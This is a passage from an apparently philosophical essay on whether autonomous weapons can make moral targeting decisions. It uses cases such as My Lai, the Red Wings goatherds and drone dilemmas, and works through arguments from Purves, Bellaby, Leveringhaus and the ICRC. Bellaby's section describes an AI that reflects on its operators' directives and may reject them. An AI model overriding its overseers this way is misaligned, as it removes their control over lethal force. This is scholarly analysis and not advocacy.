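If the model also includes a prediction that 16 rescuers would die, the condition becomes 20*q* > 3, and it recommends killing the goatherds whenever *q* is above 0.15. Frightened soldiers could easily persuade themselves that the risk was that high. The prohibition protects the goatherds because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of *q*. Luttrell's later regret is understandable, but it reflects an outcome that none of the four knew when they decided.

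The model is much less useful once it has ruled out killing. The team still had to choose between releasing the goatherds, holding them and taking them along, and a filter on attacks has no basis for ranking those options. Two versions of the case that differ in how soon a helicopter can collect the team could test for this. The team can easily hold the goatherds if the helicopter is ten minutes away, but holding them may be impractical if it cannot come before nightfall. Killing them should stay forbidden in both versions, while the choice among the other options should change. The constraint model would correctly forbid killing in both but could not choose among the other options.

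The goatherds and the girl could endanger soldiers in much the same way. Yet the law permits soldiers to kill a small child because of her radio, while it protects grown men who have no radio but may be about to walk down the mountain and give the same information. This is a sensible line for protecting civilians in general, since soldiers could otherwise kill anyone who had seen them. But it doesn't depend on how guilty or dangerous a particular person is, which is often what a conscientious soldier considers.

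### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, US soldiers killed several hundred unarmed Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, who was flying a scout helicopter, marked wounded civilians with smoke so that the troops would help them, then found that soldiers had shot them. Later he landed between advancing American troops and villagers hiding in a bunker. He told his two crewmen to open fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. He then coaxed the villagers out and persuaded other pilots to fly them to safety. His crew pulled a living child from a ditch full of bodies, and his reports to his superiors helped end the killing.

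A constraint model fitted to every rifle on the ground would have prevented the massacre, which is a very strong argument for having one. But it would not have made Thompson's helicopter crew intervene. Arkin's governor only reviews attacks that the robot's controller proposes, and it can only block or alter force. It could not have started the landing, the argument with an officer or the evacuation of villagers, because none of these was a use of force. Thompson's threat did involve force, but the governor would have worked against him, since no mission order would have obliged the crew to fire on their own side.

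Two features of Arkin's design come closer. He suggests that robots could report soldiers' misconduct, and his governor signals friendly forces to take wounded or surrendering enemies prisoner. But at My Lai the friendly forces were the danger, and Thompson's smoke, which was the same kind of signal, led them to the wounded.

Thompson's contemporaries disagreed about what he did. Some soldiers in the village had refused to shoot, many had obeyed, and others had stood by. A senior congressman thought Thompson was the one who deserved punishment. The US Army gave him and his crew medals for bravery 30 years after the massacre.

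To test a model on this case, researchers could show it two scenes from the air in which American soldiers approach the same bunker, one where the soldiers have been shooting unarmed people and one where they have been leading villagers away from the fighting. The model would need to be able to call a commander, land and evacuate people, because even a perfect model could not pass if it could only fire or hold fire. A model that intervened in both scenes would also fail, and might threaten soldiers who were doing their duty.

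To pass, the model would need another component that looks for people in danger and proposes ways to protect them. The governor could then check those proposals like any others. An army might let such a system radio for help or place itself between soldiers and civilians long before it let one aim at the army's own troops. Even without being allowed to aim at them, the system could do a good part of what Thompson did.

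### The drone dilemma

Thompson's duty to the villagers was far more important than his loyalty to the soldiers who were killing them. Other conflicts of duty are more evenly balanced. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* describes a drone that can intercept only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for a building that holds the country's defences. The drone cannot follow both a rule to protect lives and a rule to protect the defences, even though the rules do not contradict each other.

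*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) expresses a similar dilemma in formulas. A drone is sent to destroy an automated launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone can strike, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

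Bonnemains and colleagues describe each outcome by four facts: whether the civilians are safe, the drone is intact, the launcher is destroyed and the factory is out of danger. Blocking the missile keeps the civilians safe but loses the drone, spares the launcher and leaves the factory in danger. Carrying on does the reverse. They then apply three ethical theories.

- **Utilitarianism** compares results. A decision wins only if its good results are preferable to the alternative's good results and its bad results are preferable to the alternative's bad ones. With no way to compare people with property, the program reaches no verdict. If the designers rank any human good above any property, it chooses to block the missile.
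- **Deontological ethics** looks only at the nature of the decision. The designers class both decisions as good, so the program accepts both and gives no help in choosing.
- **Double effect** requires that the decision is not bad in itself, that no bad result is the means to a good one, and that the bad results are proportionate to the good ones. Blocking the missile fails because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Carrying on passes the first two conditions, and the verdict on proportionality depends on how the program compares several results at once.

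The designers offer two ways to make that comparison. The first requires every bad result to be proportionate to at least one good result. The harm to the civilians passes this test because the designers assume it is proportionate to saving the factory. The second requires every good result to have at least one bad result that is proportionate to it. Keeping the drone intact fails this test because harming people is not proportionate to it.

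| Decision | Utilitarian, no ranking | Utilitarian, people above property | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | No verdict | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Carry on | No verdict | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on the comparison |

The double-effect verdict is strange, since few people would think it wrong to sacrifice a machine to save lives. Bonnemains and colleagues also question it. The error resembles the one in the smart home, where the program ruled out evacuating people because it counted the lights as a harm. If the designers did not count the drone's loss as a bad result, double effect would permit blocking the missile under either comparison. Changing one entry in a list therefore reverses the verdict, though that entry has little to do with the moral theory.

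Designers could also rank the theories. *Adaptive reinforcement learning* describes a system called Ethicaa that discards every action its top-ranked principle rejects, then does the same with the next principle until one action remains. Under the more lenient version of proportionality, with people ranked above property, three of the six possible rankings of the theories lead the drone to block the missile and three lead it to carry on, depending only on whether utilitarianism comes before double effect. Under the stricter version, double effect rules out both decisions, so ranking it first leaves the drone no permitted action.

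Bonnemains and colleagues compare the theories with one another rather than with the judgement of officers, who might well disagree too. But officers would want facts that the formulas leave out, such as how many civilians are near the shed and who works in the factory. It would be useful to compare an automated factory with one that has 200 people inside. In the second case, people are at risk on both sides, so ranking people above property doesn't determine the choice, and the utilitarian program would again produce no verdict unless someone specified how to compare the two groups. Bonnemains and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat every effect as certain, though the second missile might miss.

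They conclude that no single theory is enough and that a machine should consider several. This would give a commander a fuller view of the choice. But a machine acting alone would still need an instruction for what to do when the theories conflict, which is the question the dilemma raised.

### What no program can always decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that there are some moral choices no computer can make, even when a right answer exists and the machine has all the information. They build their argument through four versions of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway vehicle.

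Englert and colleagues describe three trolley cases that they say are as hard for people as for robots. In the first, a trolley is heading for children, and the only other track leads to workmen, so no choice is fully right. In the second, you can stop a villain from sending the trolley at the workmen only by shooting her, but you don't know that she is about to change her mind. In the third, she is already pulling the lever, but it has rusted solid, so shooting her would again achieve nothing.

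In the last version, the villain claims to have reformed and hands over the source code she has written for a new automatic switch. A robot must detain her if any input could make the software send a trolley at the workmen, and otherwise release her. The code always determines the right answer, but no program can find it in every case.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. If a checker could always determine this, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would read any program's code, use the checker to determine whether that program would stop when given its own code as input, and then do the opposite. Given its own code, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist.

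Englert and colleagues then use the halting problem to show that a robot cannot always detect sabotaged switch software. For any program *B* and input *y*, someone can write switch software that responds to an input of length *n* by running *B* on *y* for *n* steps. If *B* stops within those steps, the software sends the trolley at the workmen. Otherwise it behaves properly. The software always finishes quickly, but it is dangerous for some input if and only if *B* eventually stops on *y*. A robot that could always tell safe switch software from dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

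The military version is set in a future where terrorists tamper with the software of driverless cars and crash whole convoys. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the code and may use deadly force only if the code is malicious. No inspection program could judge every possible vehicle correctly.

This proof is sound, but it has little bearing on most decisions to use force. It applies when the right action depends on everything a piece of software could ever do. An army faces that problem when it checks its own weapons for sabotage. The rules for a bathing soldier or a girl with a radio are easy to compute, but they give an answer that a conscientious soldier would reject.

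People probably face the same limit, though Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human inspector could do better. An engineer reading the villain's code would have an advantage in principle only if human minds could do something no computer can, and nobody has shown that they can.

The proof also concerns the worst case. Englert and colleagues concede that the impossible cases may be rare and contrived, and explain that it is difficult even to define what "most" programs would mean. Real computers have finite memory, so exhaustive checking could eventually settle any real case, but this can take a long time. A secret trigger 64 bits long has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

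Englert and colleagues recommend a practical way round the problem for software that an army buys. The manufacturer should supply a computer-checkable proof that the program meets its specification, so that the army can refuse any program without one. The same policy would be monstrous for the drones that inspect cars, because the lack of a proof is no reason to kill the passengers. Englert and colleagues support a ban on autonomous weapons, and they worry that governments will misuse their theorem to excuse a machine's crimes as mathematically unavoidable exceptions.

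### Adding the exception

A designer might reply that each of these cases reveals a missing rule, and that rules are easy to add. This works fairly well for the girl on the mountain. The rule "Do not attack children who are only observing" would have given the Rangers' answer, and a commander could issue it as a rule of engagement the same day. It would also let soldiers respond to a child in an explosive vest.

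An exception for the naked soldier is harder to write. The cases of the bath, the trousers and the cigarette have no obvious common feature that a programmer could write down. A rule against attacking soldiers who are not fighting at the moment would cover all three, but it would also cover most of an army most of the time. The code of conduct that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army in the American Civil War, for example, had a narrower rule that forbade firing on sentries except to drive them back. Walzer points out that wars restricted to open battles between soldiers who are fighting have never stayed that way for long. Such limits favour the larger and better-equipped army, so the weaker side returns to ambush and surprise.

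Bonnemains and colleagues describe logics that handle conflicting rules through exceptions, such as allowing a lie that prevents harm. They note that this is difficult because someone has to model every exception. Some philosophers think no list of exceptions could ever be complete. A more immediate problem for designers is that people usually discover the need for an exception after a machine has done the wrong thing.

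An opponent can also exploit an exception once they know about it. Scharre mentions that traders have exploited automated trading programs whose behaviour became predictable. If a drone never attacks child observers, the enemy has a reason to use more of them. Enemies can exploit human restraint too, and the fighters who sent a small girl up the mountain may well have been counting on it. But soldiers differ from one another and learn during a fight, while a trick that works against one drone will work against every drone with the same software. Nobody can suspend a battle while programmers rewrite the rule, the way financial regulators can suspend trading when prices move too fast.

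People usually make themselves less predictable by acting partly at random, as tax inspectors do when they choose whom to audit. A weapon should not do this, because it would kill some of the children the rule was meant to spare. It would be better to make children less useful to the enemy as scouts. A patrol that has been seen could move, jam the radio or search the scout, and it could vary these responses unpredictably without killing anyone. The Rangers' plan to apprehend and search people who came close was one such response. For a machine to do the same, its designers would have to give it more responses to choose from, as well as more exceptions to its rules.

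### Always allowing restraint

Another reply is to let the model decline any attack. The law rarely if ever compels a soldier to kill a particular person, so a model could hold fire on the bathing German or the girl without breaking the law. This improves on a design that fires whenever an order applies and no prohibition does.

However, a model that is allowed to hold fire still needs a rule for when to do so. If it always holds fire, it will spare the man running for the machine gun. A designer might instead make it fire only on lawful targets who are likely to harm someone, but would then have to choose the period over which to predict harm. If the period is an hour, the model will spare the man in the bath, but also a sleeping gunner who will attack at dawn. If it is a month, the model may spare neither. Orwell could decide without choosing a period, but he could not have told a programmer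 which one to use.

Restraint can also be the wrong response. At My Lai, the soldiers who refused to shoot behaved far better than those who obeyed, but the villagers in the bunker needed someone to land a helicopter and rescue them. Holding fire can also harm other people. The SEALs were right not to kill the goatherds, but if the goatherds did inform on them, 19 men died as a result of that decision. Restraint is most attractive as a default for a machine that no soldier depends on for protection.

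### Learning from cases

Designers who doubt they can write the missing rules might let the model learn them from human decisions. Bonnemains and colleagues warn that a system trained on human conduct may learn misconduct. *Adaptive reinforcement learning* describes a method that rewards an agent partly for behaving like the average person in its data. At My Lai, that method could have rewarded an agent for joining the killing or standing by. To prevent this, someone would have to give Thompson's decision more weight in the training data than the decisions of the many soldiers around him, and that person would be making the moral judgement.

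The naked soldier poses a different problem, because decent people gave conflicting answers. A model trained on Lussu, his corporal and Graves's sergeant would have two refusals and one killing in much the same moral situation. It could learn that people hesitate in such cases, which is true and useful, but the examples wouldn't settle what it should do.

The paper also describes a hybrid that compares each new situation with stored cases. If the proposed action was ethical in a similar case, the system goes ahead, and if it was unethical, the system looks for another. Someone has to define "similar". A man in a bath resembles a man asleep in one way and a man cleaning his rifle in another, so whether a weapon fires at him would depend on the definition. When the system finds no similar case, it acts first and has a neural network judge the consequences afterwards. A weapon would instead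 have to hold fire in unfamiliar situations.

Still, learning has some advantages over patching. Because a language model is trained on a great deal of writing about war and children, it might well spare Scharre's girl without a specific rule. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed similar restraint towards the child soldiers in WARBENCH. The researchers marked this as a fault, so training the model to score better on their test might remove that restraint.

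Researchers would also struggle to tell whether a model that spared the girl had learned anything general. Scharre's story, My Lai and Red Wings are all well known, so a model may just repeat the usual verdict on them. Researchers would need new scenes, such as an old man who signals with a mirror or a boy who counts vehicles for a militia. They could ask soldiers about the same scenes, then check whether the model hesitates where the soldiers do and still acts if the mirror turns out to be a detonator.

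## Is the right verdict enough if the machine does not act for moral reasons?

Suppose a model passed such tests. It spared the boy counting vehicles, acted when the old man's mirror turned out to be a detonator, and matched soldiers' judgments on hundreds of other new scenes. Some philosophers would still object to letting it kill, because it did not spare the boy out of concern for him.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave the best-known version of this objection in 2015, as one of two arguments against autonomous weapons meant to hold however good the technology became. They first argue that no machine could exercise human moral judgement, which seems to make even an approximation impossible. They then suppose that a machine could reach the right verdict every time, and argue that this still would not be enough.

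### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

A blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets out the argument about judgement in three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

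Purves and colleagues argue mainly that no such list exists. They draw on John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would "inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further, denying that general principles are part of moral judgement at all. In his view, a fact that favours an act in one situation may count against it in another. Speed, for example, may count in favour of an attack if it shortens the danger to civilians trapped nearby, but against it if it leaves civilians no time to flee. Even philosophers who believed in moral rules, such as John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross, thought that people need judgement to apply them.

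The bathing soldier is a good example of the cases McDowell said would turn up, but McDowell did not claim they would turn up often. A code that went wrong once in 10,000 decisions would be incomplete in his sense, yet it would agree with careful people far more often than the surveyed experts agreed with one another about proportionality. His argument rules out a perfect copy of human judgement, but it counts against a reliable approximation only if the exceptions are common in combat or an enemy can cause them on purpose.

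Learned components raise a different problem for the argument. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a program can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, so nobody has to write them down. Whether machines need moral judgement to be codifiable then depends on what "codifiable" means. If it means that someone could state the principles in a form people can read and apply, machines don't need this, because a trained network can sort cases without such a statement. If it means only that some computation could produce the judgements, machines do need this, but McDowell gives no reason to think such a computation is impossible. He was arguing against moral rulebooks, and a neural network's weights are not a rulebook in his sense.

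Purves and colleagues could reply that judgement needs something no computer has. They leave open what this is, but mention consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They claim that their conclusion, if correct, holds for "future iterations of AI into perpetuity". Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, also find it plausible that robots will lack capacities such as empathy that human moral decisions depend on. These capacities may well matter to whether a machine really judges. It is less clear that a machine needs them to give the same answers as someone who really judges, and Philosophical Disquisitions warns that claims that AI can never do something tend to turn out wrong.

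A hybrid only partly escapes the argument, because its written rules are what McDowell criticised. If those rules can only block attacks, the mistakes from applying them mechanically will mostly be cases in which the weapon holds fire when a thoughtful person would have attacked. Written principles can also improve learned judgement. In WARBENCH, for example, models judged the legality of plans more accurately when they had the experts' checklists. Judging legality depends more on stated principles than judging what is right does, but the result suggests that an incomplete code can still be useful.

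In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), written for the American Philosophical Association, Erich Riesen objects that the argument misdescribes the weapons. He says they are not moral agents and don't need humanlike judgement, because they extend the agency of the people who use them. Those people decide beforehand what counts as surrender and how much collateral damage is acceptable, and only testing can show whether the weapon carries out their judgements reliably. This is a good answer for judgements that people can make in advance, but McDowell was concerned with the ones they could not have foreseen.

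### Right verdicts, but no reasons

The argument about reasons needs no claim about codes, and can be put like this:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war ought to act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all.
3. Therefore, there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill, even when it decides correctly.

The requirement to act for the right reasons comes from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may wage war. That tradition has valued right intention since Augustine. Purves and colleagues also appeal to two imaginary soldiers. One hates the enemy's ethnic group and joins a just war for the chance to kill its members, but attacks only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. Neither breaks the rules, yet many people would be uneasy about sending either to fight, and more uneasy about a policy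 of recruiting thousands like them.

Purves and colleagues argue that machines do not act for reasons. On one common account, acting for a reason means acting on a belief and a desire. On another, it means treating some fact as counting in favour of the act. They think a computer does neither. When an ethical governor blocks a strike near a hospital, it uses the hospital's location in its calculation but does not regard the patients as worth protecting.

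They think this objection always counts against letting a machine make life-and-death decisions, but that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They even accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be better than an ordinary one in that respect, although it would choose whom to kill without having reasons.

The obvious reply is that outcomes matter more to civilians than motives do. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral reasons that picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would strike 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It is very hard to believe that the soldier's reasons are worth 150 more wrongful attacks, as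 someone who still preferred him would have to think. Purves and colleagues would probably agree that their objection is outweighed in this case.

The comparisons with the imaginary sociopath and racist soldiers are also weaker than they seem. Part of the unease about the sociopath is surely the suspicion that he will break the rules as soon as nobody is watching. A machine might fail too, but it has no suppressed wish to kill. The racist kills out of hatred, and the badness of that does not show that killing without a motive, as a machine does, is equally bad.

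*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) builds on this difference. It argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Preferring soldiers for their reasons alone would make sense only if they were ideal soldiers. Heller similarly objects to comparing machines with imaginary people, and the soldiers surveyed in Iraq in 2006 were not ideal. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects this argument for preferring soldiers as unsound.

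However, motives have a practical value that this exchange tends to leave out. Hugh Thompson rescued villagers at My Lai when no order or rule told him to, and his actions are hard to explain without mentioning that he cared about the villagers. Caring about civilians gives a person some guidance in situations the rules don't cover, which a machine that has only matched such people's verdicts may lack. People who judge by outcomes therefore have a reason to take motives seriously too, although testing machines on new and unusual cases could partly settle the issue.

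A machine may also be able to act for reasons that fall short of human ones. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will sometimes make mistakes and will therefore need to interpret blame and respond to it. Arkin's ethical adaptor does this crudely. Criticism from an operator can raise its guilt score and so disable weapons, which changes the robot's later behavior without changing what it treats as a reason to act. If a robot could also work out why it had been blamed and apply the lesson to a different kind of case, it would be harder to claim that it acted for no reason.

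### Bellaby's dilemma

Such a robot might be even less welcome in an army. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) distinguishes a machine that acts autonomously, without anyone overseeing its decisions, from one that has autonomy and can reflect on its instructions and reject them. He thinks neither should replace human decision-makers in weapons.

A machine that merely acts autonomously stays within the limits of its program, however much it learns. Bellaby accepts that it can carry out ethically justified actions but denies that it is a full ethical agent, because it remains an instrument of its operators' will. The operators are therefore responsible for what it does, but the more it learns for itself, the less they can control or predict its decisions. His example is signature strikes, in which US forces have attacked unidentified people whose behaviour matched a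 pattern associated with militants. If a drone applied such a pattern itself, its operators might have to answer for killings they neither chose nor expected.

A machine with autonomy would avoid this problem, because it could decide for itself how to evaluate a situation. But it could disagree with its creators and ignore their directives, and they could rule this out only by taking away its autonomy. Bellaby concludes that such a machine would be too unpredictable for military use.

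The difficulty with this conclusion is that armies already deploy people who can reflect on orders and refuse them, and military law even requires them to refuse plainly unlawful ones. If critical reflection makes a machine too dangerous, why doesn't it make a soldier too dangerous? The likely answer is scale, since thousands of drones running the same software might reach the same strange conclusion at once. Officers also have long experience with how people disobey, but none with machines that have views of their own.

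A designer could try to avoid the dilemma by letting a machine reflect only on whether to hold back. It could decline an attack for reasons of its own but never begin one that its rules or operators had not approved. This would answer much of Bellaby's worry about a weapon that turns on its creators. But soldiers who depended on the weapon for protection could still reasonably object when it decided to hold back.

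### The choice not to kill

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues that human agency in war consists in being able to refuse an order, and he places great value on this ability. Soldiers have often refused when told to fire. An autonomous weapon will attack once it has selected a target that fits its program, so removing people from the moment of attack makes it impossible to reconsider the decision to kill.

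One of three challenges Leveringhaus considers is that combatants have no right to be spared by enemy combatants, so it is unclear what they lose when a machine makes sparing them impossible. He answers that rights are not all that matters, and that pity or mercy can make it better not to kill someone you may legally kill.

Modern weapons already distance people from their targets. A bomber pilot at high altitude may have little idea who is below and little chance to reconsider. Leveringhaus replies that the pilot still has to decide to release the bomb, but he accepts that an operator supervising a fast-moving system may have almost no real chance to override it. His argument would then count against several weapons that armies now use.

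The last challenge is that large reductions in casualties could justify giving up the possibility that a soldier will spare an enemy, since doing so usually goes beyond what duty requires. Leveringhaus accepts this trade-off in principle but wants defenders of autonomous weapons to prove the gains. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) instead places the burden on advocates of a ban, because they are asking governments to give up a potentially transformative military technology. The disagreement matters because good evidence is scarce, so whoever bears the burden loses by default. It seems reasonable to require proof from those who want to use a weapon, but less reasonable to require it before allowing research.

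An obvious objection to Leveringhaus is that a machine can refuse too. A governor blocks attacks, and a hybrid trained on merciful decisions might spare the man in the bath. *Autonomous refusal in lethal weapons*, an essay from the University of Southern Denmark, grants that the practical results of such a refusal might be indistinguishable from those of a person's deliberate compliance with the law. It calls the machine's behaviour "some third thing", neither quite compliance nor quite non-compliance. The distinction makes no difference to the man in the bath, but it matters for a later target whose situation resembles nothing in the rules or the training data, because then somebody needs to be able to change their mind for a reason that nobody thought of in advance.

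### Dignity and responsibility

The International Committee of the Red Cross invited Leveringhaus, Sparrow and other experts to discuss these issues in August 2017, and published its own conclusions in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The report acknowledges that the main ethical case for the weapons is about results, since greater precision might reduce harm to civilians. But it considers the most enduring objections to be those that do not depend on how good the technology is.

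The committee wants a direct link between what a person intends and what the weapon eventually does. It argues that how someone comes to be killed matters as well as whether they are killed, and that leaving the decision to a machine undermines the dignity of the soldiers it targets and the civilians it endangers. It also holds that people cannot transfer their moral responsibility to a machine or an algorithm. These concerns are more acute for weapons aimed at people than for those aimed at objects such as incoming missiles.

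The ICRC finds some legal support for the objections in the Martens Clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause still protects people under "the principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. Opinion polls up to 2018 suggested that the public generally opposed autonomous weapons. However, lawyers disagree about whether the clause could itself make a weapon unlawful, and poll respondents may have been expressing discomfort with the idea of killer robots rather than a considered view.

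Leveringhaus defends human agency but is not persuaded by the argument from dignity. A person who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers has already decided that they may die, and the machine only selects which of them to hit. Killing in war is often that arbitrary. An artillery crew may never know why a shell killed one soldier and not the man beside him. Some human attackers also do not reflect on the value of the lives they take. NATO's pilots in the Kosovo war bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw their targets. If killing without such reflection violates dignity, much of modern warfare already violates it.

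Two of the philosophers behind the 2015 arguments have since tried to explain what is different about a machine. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, so an army that sends machines against them breaks the terms on which they fight. This argument would distinguish a robot from a distant pilot. But it relies on an agreement that no soldier has made, and a conscript under fire might well prefer a machine that recognised surrender more reliably than a frightened teenager. It also doesn't explain what is different about a machine harming civilians, who have given up no rights to anyone.

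In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow looks for the answer in the respect that fighters owe to their enemies' humanity. He concedes that the strongest form of his argument depends on regarding the robot, not the person who sent it, as the killer. That is a large concession, because many defenders of the weapons would say the killer is the person.

The same issue arises over responsibility, and Leveringhaus gives several reasons to doubt that nobody could fairly take the blame for an autonomous weapon's crimes. Commanders who deploy a weapon they know may behave unexpectedly choose to impose that risk on others, and they can be reckless even if they could not foresee the exact accident. Responsibility also includes duties to supervise a weapon in future, which remain even if it has surprised someone in the past. On some theories of killing, an attack is permissible because of the threat the target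 poses, whether or not anyone can be blamed for the attack. States can also pay for the wrongs of people outside their control. The United States compensated victims' families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage in Afghanistan.

These replies show that someone can usually answer for a machine's mistakes. But a bereaved family could receive compensation from a government without learning whose carelessness was to blame. Leveringhaus himself ultimately objects to the weapons' unpredictability, and thinks deploying them would be reckless in most of the places where states have recently fought.

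### Whose reasons are they?

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both of the 2015 arguments and contends that they rest on an incoherent assumption. One way to support this claim is to ask who decides to kill. If the machine really decides, it is odd to deny that it has any of the features of an agent. If it does not, the people who built and deployed it made the decision, and they can have good moral reasons. A general who programs a weapon to destroy the tanks advancing on a town may be acting to save the people who live there, and the weapon, like an artillery shell, needs no motive of its own.

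Other defences develop the same idea. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from those to which users offload it, and argues that even an unsupervised weapon can extend its user's will. MacIntosh (2017) compares sending a robot into battle with sending a soldier, since in both cases a commander relies on an agent he does not directly control. He grants, however, that some elements of Kant's ethics would require a machine that can set goals and care about them. Burri, quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, argues that robots do not have to be sophisticated moral deliberators if a conscientious officer uses them only where they can recognise conditions that make killing permissible.

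This reply works well when the task is narrow, since the general's reason for attacking tanks covers each tank in the column. It works less well for a hybrid with a broad task and a learned moral component, because the officer who deploys it may know nothing about the people it will encounter. She trusts it because it is usually right. That is a reason to rely on it, as one might rely on a good adviser, but not a reason to kill a particular man. *Autonomised harming* (Eggert, 2023) raises the peculiar possibility that handing harmful acts to AI might make normally impermissible acts permissible. Anyone who relies on the deployers' reasons to answer the objection should want to rule that out by holding deployers to the standards they would face if they fired the weapons themselves.

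Riesen adds an argument for autonomous weapons that does not require them to fight better than people. In 2010, Strawser defended remotely piloted drones on the principle that states should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. Riesen extends the principle to psychological harm and to "moral risk", the risk of becoming blameworthy. He argues that a state fighting a just war would have strong reasons to use an autonomous weapon that complied with the law as well as the average human-operated system did. Fewer young soldiers would have to kill, and responsibility would move up the chain of command and out to companies, governments and the bodies that set the rules. Because losing a robot does no direct moral harm, the robot could also take more risks to avoid killing. He cites John Canning's proposal for a machine that would target weapons instead of the people holding them.

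To show that spreading blame is good in itself, Riesen compares a lone commander with a panel of eleven people who vote on a drone strike. He thinks the badness of blame grows faster than its amount, as he believes the badness of pain does. He gives no formula, but suppose that a total amount of blame *C* falls equally on *n* people and that its badness for each person is their share raised to some power *k* greater than 1. The total badness is then:

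*n* × (*C* / *n*)ᵏ = *C*ᵏ / *n*ᵏ⁻¹

If *k* is 2, the panel's blame is only one-eleventh as bad as the commander's. But blame also makes people careful, and a formula that measures only how bad blame is for them omits this effect. Riesen acknowledges that sharing responsibility might make drone pilots kill more readily, but replies that it cannot affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. But sharing responsibility could affect the engineers who test the weapon and the officials who approve it, since each might assume that someone else had checked.

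His argument about risk to soldiers is stronger, especially against Strawser. Someone who thinks that saving pilots' lives justifies drones has to explain why protecting soldiers further would not justify a machine with the same error rate. Purves and colleagues can answer that the machine's lack of reasons outweighs the added protection, but they would then be asking some soldiers to die for the sake of that objection.

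### If a hybrid matched the experts

If a hybrid model agreed with a panel of experts on all 3,000 independent paired cases in a test, including some with lawful targets whom the experts agreed to spare, its failure rate on paired cases of this kind would probably be below 1 in 1,000. People who think the right verdict is enough and people who think the machine must also act for moral reasons would then both have to concede something.

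Those who think judgement cannot be codified could no longer claim that machines cannot approximate it across that range of cases. They could still expect failures elsewhere, but they would need to describe some and give a reason to think that combat often produces them. Bellaby would have to soften his complaint that operators take the blame for decisions they cannot reasonably predict, since such a record would help them predict those decisions. Leveringhaus would have to accept that a machine can reproduce many of the merciful decisions he values. He could still deny that anyone could change the decision once the machine was in the air.

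Purves and colleagues granted from the start that the verdicts might be right, so the result would not refute their argument about reasons, but it would make the argument harder to weigh. They could not say that a machine that passed so many paired cases was unable to detect morally relevant facts. They would have to explain what the missing attitude adds when it changes no decision in the test, and how many deaths would be too many to accept for its sake. The ICRC would face the same question about dignity. Both could reasonably answer that the number of dead is not all that matters about killing, but they would have to defend that answer to the families of people whom a better machine would have spared.

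Defenders of the weapons would also have to make concessions. A case can be scored only if the experts agree on it, so a perfect result would provide no evidence about strikes on which they disagree. It would also show only that the hybrid matches rested experts on written or recorded scenes, not that it saves more civilians than soldiers do in a war. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* and other defences based on outcomes would still need that comparison with soldiers. Those who say that the moral reasons belong to the deployers would have to accept limits on where a hybrid may be used, because deployers can have reasons only for the kinds of attack they understand and expect.

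The objection that a machine does not act for moral reasons applies most directly to a model that makes the decision itself. When a model only advises, the officer who acts on its advice can supply the moral reasons if she has looked at the facts and has her own reasons for acting. If she approves a strike only because the system is usually right, she is in much the same position as someone who launched an autonomous weapon and left the decision to it.

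## Can a hybrid recognise the decisions it should leave to a person?

An officer can supply the moral reasons for an attack only if she gets to consider the case. This suggests a weaker claim, that hybrids need to decide only clear cases and can defer the rest, withholding a verdict so that a person decides. The claim is attractive because experts are most likely to agree on clear cases, such as a fighter standing with his hands up. For this to work, the model would have to tell clear cases from unclear ones, and someone would have to be able to think properly about the cases it handed over.

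### Confidence thresholds

The simplest rule for deferral uses the model's confidence. Suppose the model estimates a probability *p* that its verdict is right, a wrong verdict costs *C*, and interrupting a person costs *c*. If the person is always right, the model should defer when its expected mistakes cost more than the interruption:

(1 − *p*)*C* > *c*, or *p* < 1 − *c*/*C*

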